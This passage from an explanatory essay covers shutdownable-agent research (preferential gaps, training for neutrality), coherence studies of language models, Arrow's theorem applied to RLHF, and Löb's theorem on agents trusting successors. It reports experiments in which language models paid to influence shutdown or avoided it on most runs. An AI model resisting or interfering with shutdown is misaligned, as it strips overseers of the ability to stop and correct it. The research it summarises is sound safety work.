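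With a preferential gap, however, it can lack a preference between shutdown and both, just as an extra dollar did not settle the choice between the egg and the album. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a formula for a shutdownable agent but did not find one. According to EJT, they considered only agents with complete preferences because they believed that coherence arguments required completeness. If he is right, they overlooked a possible solution because of a mistaken impossibility argument.

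In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) develops this escape by proposing to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from the start of a run to shutdown. Such an agent prefers three coins in ten steps to two in ten steps, but has no preference between either of these and one coin in five steps. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It should therefore not give up anything to postpone or hasten its shutdown.

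Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. They make obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than the task, so that no gain on the task can justify evading shutdown. This strict priority has its own drawback, because an agent that followed it literally would sacrifice any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobeying by one in a billion.

### Training agents to have gaps

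Thornley and his collaborators train such agents with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a trajectory length within a series of runs. To maximise its reward, the agent must vary the length at random and do as well as it can at whatever length it gets. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collected coins in a small grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the game.

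The agents received scores for usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the number of coins an agent collects as a fraction of the most it could collect in a game of that length. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent divides its games between the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, an 80–20 split scores about 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Random choice could also come from indifference, but an agent that still splits evenly when the longer game offers more coins behaves as if it has a gap in its preferences.

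Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks that had to play on grids they had not seen in training, and to language models. A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results for two standard training methods, PPO and A2C, and for four language models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters:

| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
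|---|---|---|
| Grid agents, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agents, A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Four language models | 0.990 to 0.998 | 0.65 to 0.88 |

The grid agents were 11% (PPO) and 17% (A2C) more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, so the training did not make them less competent, at least on this measure.

In a harder test, language models faced a situation unlike their training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Interference had been the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and these shares fell to 1% and 0%. This fall is encouraging, but a model that picks its answers at random according to their probabilities would still interfere in about a quarter of cases, whereas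 an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's condition would never pay to interfere.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown theorem supports fears of catastrophe, because it describes what an agent wants when nobody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather keep whatever it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down gives an AI agent evidence that carrying on may do great harm, and this alone could make it prefer shutdown. An agent that respects human wishes will also care whether it interfered with the shutdown button after a request, which violates the theorem's last assumption. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train agents directly not to interfere. Thorstad answers that this matters only if agents are otherwise willing to ignore urgent warnings, which needs a separate argument.

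The experiments he discusses give him some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. A clear request makes a large difference, but these tasks involved no serious harm and cannot show how an agent would act with much more at stake.

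Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse than their usefulness scores suggest. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one presses it only half the time. If the short game were worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 coins and the neutral one 50.5 on average. Both would still have perfect usefulness scores, because each agent is compared only with others whose games last the same number of steps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

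The loss can be any number of coins, but with two equally likely run lengths it is never more than half of what the agent could have had. With more lengths, it can be a larger share. Some of the loss is intended, because the button delays shutdown and the training is meant to prevent the agent from always pressing it to collect more coins. How much the loss matters depends on how often useful work requires an agent to prolong its own run without permission.

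### How coherent language models are

The prediction that more capable systems will be more coherent has some support. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, in both orders, and asked which the model preferred. They looked for cycles among sets of three outcomes. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. A single utility function also fitted the choices of larger models better.

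Later studies are more mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often. One such model, a small version of Qwen3, came close to maximising expected winnings when gambling, but almost never gambled when prompted to act out fear. A model's preferences may therefore be coherent under each prompt but change from one prompt to another.

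*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 results, but only 8 when the model also had to choose the same way at least nine times in ten. No model was consistent across all 12 sets, which differed in how serious the cases were and in the order of the options.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), most models scored almost perfectly on completeness when choosing between investment portfolios. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that an agent's comparison of two options should not depend on what else is available. (A condition in Arrow's theorem has the same name.) Thornley's shutdown theorem assumes something similar, so it may not apply exactly to these models. Labels also strongly influenced some models.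 Gemma 4 scored zero on a test of whether it treated two identical portfolios alike.

None of this shows whether language models have preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive choices as a sign of complete preferences, but an indifferent agent also has complete preferences and does not choose decisively. Their prompt required the answer "A" or "B", so a model with a gap could not report it. To detect gaps, researchers would need to find pairs between which a model divides its choices evenly, then improve one option slightly and check whether the split stays even.

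Developers may also decide the matter by how they train their systems. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising models whenever no utility function could explain their choices, and cites work in which researchers built money pumps that exploited existing models. Such penalties would push models towards complete preferences, the opposite of what Thornley's training does. Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough for good behaviour, because a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible goal.

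## From 1951: Arrow's theorem on combining preferences

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a short list of modest-looking conditions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1951 in *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concerned the preferences of one agent, whereas Arrow asked how to combine the preferences of several. The theorem doesn't support the conclusions some people have drawn from it, that no group decision can be fair or that nobody can align an AI system with the values of many people. However, later theorems blocked several of the ways around it.

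### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Suppose that, of three voters, 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every alternative loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. This problem also gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the group first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it first votes between B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

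Earlier writers had studied one voting method at a time. Arrow listed properties that a method should have and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks all the alternatives from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
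- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.

The theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two voters. Freeborn and colleagues reverse these numbers, giving three voters and two alternatives. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets every condition, because a cycle needs at least three alternatives.

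### How one voter comes to decide everything

A standard proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one alternative to another, the procedure ranks the two the same way, whatever everyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the group of all voters decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and repeats this step until only one person is left.

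The proof first shows that a group that can overrule everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair. Suppose the procedure puts A above B whenever the group's members prefer A and all outsiders prefer B. Now suppose the members rank A above B above C, and the outsiders put B above both A and C. The procedure puts A above B by assumption and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must put A above C. This holds however the outsiders rank A against C, and by independence only preferences between A and C matter, so the group is decisive for A over C. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

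Now take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it into two parts, and give the voters these rankings:

- The first part: A, B, C
- The second part: B, C, A
- Everyone else: C, A, B

Both parts prefer B to C, so the procedure puts B above C. If it puts A at least level with B, it must also put A above C, although only the first part prefers A to C. If it puts B above A instead, only the second part prefers B to A. Either way, one part has overruled everyone else on some pair, and is therefore decisive on every pair. We can keep dividing the decisive part in this way until it is a single person, who is then a dictator.

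These rankings form Condorcet's cycle, with groups in place of single voters. Unrestricted domain matters because it allows this cycle, which the proof uses.

### What Arrow stated and what he built in

Arrow included social ordering in his definition of a "social welfare function", the mathematical object that represents a procedure, rather than listing it as a separate condition. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that requiring a social ordering treats a group as if it were a person. Arrow later answered that a consistent ranking prevents the result from depending on the path taken to it, as happens when someone controls the agenda.

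A less visible premise is that each voter supplies only a ranking, so the procedure cannot use information about how strongly anyone prefers A to B, or whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss. Arrow excluded this information deliberately because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But rankings also exclude grades such as "good" and "bad", which need not measure strength of preference. In a 2012 interview, he acknowledged that his theorem did not cover grading. The setup also rules out chance, since the same rankings must always give the same result.

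Arrow called his conditions value judgements and accepted that they do not suit every problem. Each of the following ways to avoid his result gives up a condition he stated or a premise he built into the theorem.

### Preferences along a line

In 1948, Duncan Black had already found a way to avoid the impossibility by relaxing unrestricted domain. Suppose people are choosing a temperature for a shared office. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Black proved that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the favourites are put in order.

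This works because the middle one of any three settings is never anyone's last choice of the three. In Condorcet's cycle, each alternative is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement along a line makes the preferences single-peaked. Morreau (2025) leaves this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

People's preferences must actually fit the restriction, and knowing something about them is not always enough. Arrow noted that if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a procedure need not handle unselfish rankings. But suppose three selfish people consider three divisions, which give them, in order, 60, 40 and 0 per cent; 0, 60 and 40; and 40, 0 and 60. Two of the three prefer the second division to the first, two prefer the third to the second, and two prefer the first to the third, so majority voting still produces a cycle.

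Groups may also avoid cycles when their preferences are only roughly single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that cycles are probable in large electorates if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Some experimental evidence also suggests that discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

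### Counting positions

Most familiar voting methods for three or more alternatives violate independence. In the Borda count with four alternatives, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to their second, two to their third and one to their last. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B then wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed which of A and B they prefer, and two of the three still prefer B.

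This example shows two drawbacks. The result for A and B depends on preferences about C and D, and the first voter can gain by lying. When critics raised the problem of dishonest voting, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his method was for honest people.

Whether independence is worth keeping depends on which alternatives are really irrelevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it seems right that a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But independence also rules out considering what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Where a voter ranked Nader might be evidence of how strongly that voter preferred Gore to Bush.

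### Settling for less than a ranking

A group might not need a full ranking. Suppose we require only its strict preferences, not its ties, to be transitive. The group can then treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, yet prefer A to C. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, but the procedure he used to show it was unattractive.

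Allan Gibbard proved in the same year that every such procedure creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each veto any strict preference they oppose. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the procedure treats people equally but declares a tie whenever two of them disagree.

A group could also leave some alternatives unranked relative to each other, as an agent with preferential gaps does. The simplest such rule ranks one alternative above another only when everyone prefers it. This avoids both cycles and dictators, but it doesn't resolve the disagreements that people wanted the procedure to settle.

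### Utilities without comparison

In 1970, Sen replaced rankings with utilities. He first considered cardinal utilities like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary, and assumed that utilities can't be compared between people. Cardinal utilities add information about strength of preference, but Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states the result in a form that separates independence from non-comparability.

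The extra information is useless. Suppose someone gives A a utility of 5 and B a utility of 3. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, 100 and 0 would represent her preferences equally well, so we can infer only that she prefers A. To find out how much she prefers it, we would need a third alternative for comparison, and the independence condition doesn't allow us to use one.

If we can compare people, other procedures become possible. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out which ones remain for each kind of comparison, when Arrow's other conditions still apply:

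| What we can compare between people | Procedures that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | Adding utilities, possibly with different weights for different people |
| Levels of utility | Judging each alternative by one person's utility in it, such as the worst-off person's |

If we also require equal treatment and can compare only people's gains and losses, we must rank options by the sum of utilities, apart from how we break ties. If we can instead compare only people's utility levels, we must rank options by the utility of one position, such as the worst-off or the third worst-off person. If we then require that worse-off people get at least as much weight as better-off people, that position must be the worst-off.

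Each row of the table gives a complete list of procedures, with a proof that the list is complete. Theorists specify which changes to the utility numbers leave the information unchanged, such as giving each person a new zero point. They then require the procedure to give the same result before and after any such change, and work out which procedures satisfy this. Anyone who accepts a row's conditions and kind of information has no need to look for other procedures. The proof is a stronger reason to think the list complete than many people's failure to extend it would be.

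### Gaps in the classification

The proofs do not show that the rows cover every kind of information. Baccelli points out that a more informative scale for each person provides another escape, though specialists had come to describe the choice as one between comparing people's welfare and giving up independence. Suppose each person's utility is always positive and has a real zero, so that only the unit is arbitrary. We can then multiply people's utilities. If moving from B to A doubles one person's utility and reduces another's by a third, the product is multiplied by 2 × ⅔ = 4/3, so A is better. Changing either person's unit doesn't affect this result, and the calculation uses no third alternative.

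The multiplication rule requires knowing where each person's zero lies. Baccelli also argues that the rule does compare people, since it weighs one person's proportional gain against another's proportional loss. In his view, every non-dictatorial escape from Arrow's theorem that keeps weak Pareto and an essentially unrestricted domain compares people in some way. The Borda count, for example, compares positions in people's rankings rather than their welfare.

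Roberts found a hidden premise in the row on gains and losses. Suppose we know only that, in a move from B to A, one person's gain is larger than a second person's loss, which is larger than a third's. We cannot tell whether the gain is larger than the two losses combined. We could tell from utility numbers, but only because someone calibrated them using differences between other alternatives. If we exclude that information too, as a strict reading of independence requires, the only remaining procedure adds the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else.

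People may also disagree about whether Ann's gain exceeds Bob's loss, and a group would then have to combine their opinions. In *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Roberts (1996) proved that under mild conditions only a dictatorial method can do this if the opinions compare no more than levels and differences of utility. If they also compare ratios, a multiplication rule becomes possible.

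Grades have a similar problem. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that each voter grade every alternative and that the group rank alternatives by their median grades. This meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But Morreau proved in 2016 that if voters may have very different standards for the same grade, their grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Grading therefore avoids the problem only if voters mean roughly the same thing by a grade such as "good".

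### Strategic voting and lotteries

A group that needs only a winner can ignore the rest of the ranking, but it may still want voters to be honest. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about this, with conditions much like Arrow's. If a procedure accepts any rankings, always chooses exactly one winner, and allows at least three alternatives to win, then either it has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

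The theorem does not show that people will often vote strategically. Voting strategically with success requires knowing a good deal about the other votes, and for some procedures the calculation is very hard. When preferences are single-peaked, choosing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie.

A group can partly escape the impossibility by drawing one ballot at random and choosing that voter's favourite. Everyone then has a reason to be honest and an equal chance of deciding. But if 99 people want A and one person wants B, B wins one time in a hundred, and a compromise that is everyone's second choice never wins. In 1978 Gibbard extended his analysis to procedures that use chance. He showed, roughly, that if such a procedure never rewards strategic voting, it must be a lottery over simpler procedures in which either one person determines the result or only two results are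 possible.

These results narrow the argument from Arrow's theorem. The argument has no loopholes for procedures that use only rankings, accept every combination of them, judge each pair separately and always produce a full ranking, because the goal of designing such a procedure is itself mathematical. It does not follow that no fair procedure exists, because a particular group may be able to do without one of these features.

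### Choosing a plan for a forest

Freeborn and colleagues also use the Forest Service's planning in the Shoshone National Forest to show how the theorem can guide the design of a procedure. They describe how the Service could have found a majority winner.

The Service had to prepare an environmental impact statement, and the rules for these statements put the alternative plans in a natural order. It could also count its own vote twice to make the number of votes odd. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that majority voting would then produce a winner. They add that this order and the parties' similar access to information would make strategic voting easier to detect, giving the Service less reason to insist on independence.

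Besides a natural order of plans, Black's result requires each party's preferences to be single-peaked along that order. A local business might fail this requirement by ranking extensive drilling first, because it would bring customers, no drilling second, because it would protect tourism, and a small project last, because it would do neither. Counting the Service's vote twice also gives it more power than the other parties. The theorem is useful here because it shows that the planners should check the shape of the parties' preferences, and which conditions they might relax.

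### Training AI on the judgements of many people

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences.

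Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, used Arrow's theorem to argue that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically. His list of Arrow's conditions omits unrestricted domain, so a reader may not notice that restricting the allowed preferences is a way around the theorem. His claim also differs from Arrow's. Many voting rules exist, but each violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Developers have to choose among them, so Mishra's recommendation that they disclose their choice makes sense.

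He also concluded from a theorem Sen published in 1970 that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd consider who should read a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then himself, then Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. If each may decide about his own reading, "nobody" ranks above "Prude", and "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so weak Pareto completes a cycle. Sen proved that no procedure that accepts all rankings and avoids cycles can both respect unanimous preferences and give even two people such a private sphere.

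Mishra's own example does not produce this conflict. Two people rank three statements about a political party. The first puts a neutral statement highest, then one calling the party fascist, then one denying that it is. The second puts the denial highest, then the neutral statement, then the accusation. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences requires ranking the neutral statement above the accusation and the denial above the neutral statement. The second person's ranking satisfies both demands. It also respects the only preference the two people share, for the neutral statement over the accusation.

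Sen's theorem is still correct, but the claim that it applies to AI is weak. The theorem concerns one ranking of complete states of society, while a language model can answer different users differently, so nobody has to vote on how an assistant should talk to one user in private. Mishra in effect accepts this way around the theorem when he recommends models aligned with particular groups of users. The conflict returns only when people care about what a model says to others, as Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading in Sen's example.

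Vincent Conitzer and colleagues drew a more constructive lesson in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They note that Arrow's theorem led to a huge literature on what becomes possible when his conditions are weakened, including comparisons of the strengths and weaknesses of many methods. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that voting and RLHF are different settings, so theorems about one may need reinterpretation before they apply to the other.

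### What standard training already gives up

RLHF already uses one of the known ways around Arrow's theorem. The usual training method, Bradley-Terry, assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores. If people compare every pair equally often and each answer can receive any score, the best-fitting scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. This is because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins.

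Standard training therefore violates independence and has the same drawbacks as the Borda count. In the earlier example with four alternatives, a reward model would score A higher than B in the second case, although two of the three people prefer B. Near-copies of an answer can also change the scores of other answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reports that Procaccia and colleagues regained a form of protection against such copies in 2025 by reweighting the comparisons during training.

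Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces fixed scores with a lottery over answers, chosen so that no answer beats it in more than half of comparisons. In Condorcet's cycle, this lottery gives each answer a probability of one third. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. Peter Fishburn studied the same rule for elections in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries", and papers including one by Maura-Rivero and colleagues in 2025 made the connection explicit.

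Maximal lotteries guarantee that an answer with majority support against every rival will win, which the Borda count does not. They do not produce a full ranking, and Gibbard's result on voting rules that use chance implies that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. They also offer little to minorities. If 51% of people put the same answer first, the lottery selects it every time, however strongly the other 49% object.

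### When a reward model overrules everyone

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text. This lets them score answers that nobody has compared, but it also means they cannot give every answer an arbitrary score. In 2024 Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. They found that even when each person also judges answers by a weighted sum, the best-fitting model can violate weak Pareto by giving a higher score to an answer that everyone considers worse.

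Arrow's theorem does not explain this, since the Borda count satisfies weak Pareto. Hollender and Kraiczy give a small example of what goes wrong. One person judges three answers by two features and cares mostly about the second:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | slightly below 0 | slightly above 0 |

The person likes *a* best and slightly prefers *c* to *b*. The comparisons of *a* with *b* and *c* involve large differences in the first feature, so if the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, the model fits these comparisons best by putting almost all its weight on that feature. It then scores *b* above *c*. This mistake adds little to the training loss because *b* and *c* are so similar. When several people disagree, the weights need no explicit limit, because large score differences on disputed comparisons already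 increase the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to training in which written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace voters. A response could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. They prove that this can still happen with two more flexible kinds of reward model. One is polynomials of any fixed degree, and the other is neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, for a suitable limit on the size of the networks' parameters.

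These are worst-case results. For each degree, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a set of answers on which the reward model fails, and the set grows from 8 answers at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. The results rule out a guarantee for all data, but they do not show how often large reward models contradict a unanimous preference in practice.

There are two known ways to regain the guarantee. Ge and colleagues adapted a rule from voting theory that satisfies weak Pareto and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever one exists, but developers who adopted it would have to stop choosing the reward model by minimising a standard training loss. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the standard kind of training and changed the data. They proved that, under some further assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimous preferences if the compared answers differ equally in every direction and by the same amount.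 Even then, the model may fail to reproduce the majority's ranking. Developers can choose which comparisons to collect, but nobody has yet proved that data only roughly like this would be enough.

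## From 1955: Löb's theorem and agents that trust their successors

Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied it to AI systems that redesign themselves, in a draft paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They showed that, in the most obvious setup, an agent that acts only on proof cannot approve a successor that reasons as well as it does. Researchers have since found several ways around this "Löbian obstacle", most of which replace proof with something weaker.

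### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a formal system that includes the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". T can express such claims about itself because it can encode proofs as numbers. The theorem is:

> If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept this for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if T can prove φ itself.

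The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods for constructing self-referential sentences guarantee that L exists. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proves L, it also proves what L amounts to, which is □L → φ.
2. T can check its own proofs, so if it proves L, it also proves □L. Together with □L → φ, this gives a proof of φ.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
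4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
6. T can check that proof, so it proves □L.
7. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

Suppose φ is "0 = 1". If T could prove its own consistency, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. It could then prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, T would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

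### Why the parent cannot approve its successor

Suppose an agent, the parent, takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will achieve the agent's goal or change nothing important. The parent considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the parent must first prove in T that building it is safe.

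The parent can read the successor's design and prove that the successor will act only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action will be safe, the parent must also prove □φ → φ for every action the successor might take, where φ is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle rules this out, because it requires that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

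The problem arises even if the successor never acts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved a claim. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within T, but can infer only that the claim is provable, not that it is true. It has to check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows the proof will pass.

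Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that the difficulty comes from building the formalism in the most straightforward way, and they did not present any of this as a barrier to AI. Their paper gives two technical methods of avoiding the difficulty, which they said only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

### Weaker successors and a false belief

A parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T+1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 be T+1 plus the same assumption about T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+1 can build one that uses T, but an agent that starts with T+100 can have only a hundred generations of such successors. An agent that starts with T+ω, which includes the assumption that every T+*n* is sound, also runs out of successors eventually, because it must give its first successor some particular T+*n*, and *n* is finite.

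The later agents also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all hydras at once. Adding the assumption that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general statement provable.

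Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided this decline with an endless list of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, all containing T, in which each system trusts the next. No system is supposed to trust itself, so Löb's theorem should not make any of them inconsistent. The simplest form of this idea fails because T₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ when every index goes up by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove anything.

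They repaired this by making the trust conditional. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and T can confirm this for any particular number by calculation. Each agent can therefore approve the next, however long the sequence runs. But T cannot prove that the condition holds for all numbers, because that would prove ZF consistent, and T is too weak to do that. So T₀ can't raise every index and trust itself.

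The drawback is that T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every number. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some number, and so that ZF is inconsistent. Almost every mathematician believes that ZF is consistent, and nobody would want to build the opposite belief into a real agent.

Their other method adds an unspecified number *k* to the axioms. As long as *k* is above zero, an agent may trust its successor's proofs, but when the successor proves an action safe for *k* steps, the agent concludes only that the action is safe for *k* − 1. The axioms are consistent however large *k* is, so an outsider can see that the guarantee can last for any number of steps. But it is unclear what *k* would mean to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both methods as evidence that the obstacle is avoidable, not as realistic designs.

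### Changing what permits an action

The obstacle depends on the premise that an agent may act only after proving "this action is safe", which Weaver gave up. The simplest replacement would also permit an action when the agent proves "T proves that this action is safe". This solves the problem of the theorem-proving assistant, but an agent might prove "either this action is safe, or T proves that it is" without being able to prove either half. The action should be permissible whichever half is true, yet the agent can't prove either of the statements that would permit it.

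Weaver therefore added a term, "assertible", for claims that have a perfect rational justification. His system allows the inference from A to "A is assertible", but it has no general principle that whatever is assertible is true. He also dropped the rule that a claim or its negation must hold, at least for claims about assertibility. With these restrictions, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then proposed that if a claim permits an action, the claim's being assertible permits it too. He showed that this is safe for arithmetic by proving that, if the underlying axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical claim assertible.

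He also proved that one of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's hopes was unattainable. They had asked whether a system could be designed so that whenever it proves "for every *n*, I can prove A(*n*)", it also proves "for every *n*, A(*n*)". Let A(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that every instance is provable, because if *n* does not encode such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if *n* does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. But "for every *n*, A(*n*)" means that the system is consistent, which it cannot prove if it is consistent. So no consistent system that contains arithmetic can have the property.

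Weaver acknowledged that a successor that acts is much harder to handle, because the parent has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. One of his answers was to let the successor think but not act. In the other, each agent has to prove that its goal is assertibly assertible, and so on through many layers, with one layer fewer for each generation. An endless series of agents then needs a number of layers that can keep falling without reaching zero, which no ordinary number can do. Weaver thought a more conventional solution was unlikely unless somebody changed the problem.

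### Whether trust was wrongly defined

One critic accepted all the mathematics but denied that it created an obstacle. The critic argued that if an agent's reasoning is in fact sound, others can rely on its proofs without first proving it sound. The critic added that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition under which an agent cannot trust even itself must be a bad one.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied that trust here means willingly relying on another agent for critical tasks. Designers want agents to have this kind of trust. Agents that act only on proof lack it, which Demski saw as a reason to reject such agents and keep the definition. The parent still lacks the proof it needs to build the successor if both act only on proofs in T, and if only the successor is restricted this way, the parent has built something weaker than itself. The critic conceded that making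 sure a successor does what it has promised is a separate problem, but Demski considered it the original one.

Demski did accept a related response, which is to let an agent use logic as a tool without basing its decision procedure on logic. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to describe or design that procedure in logical terms.

Another reader of the 2013 paper suggested that a parent need only check that its successor is bound by the same restrictions, including the one on building further successors. The reader noted that the agents could then never improve their system of logic.

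### Dropping a condition of Löb's proof

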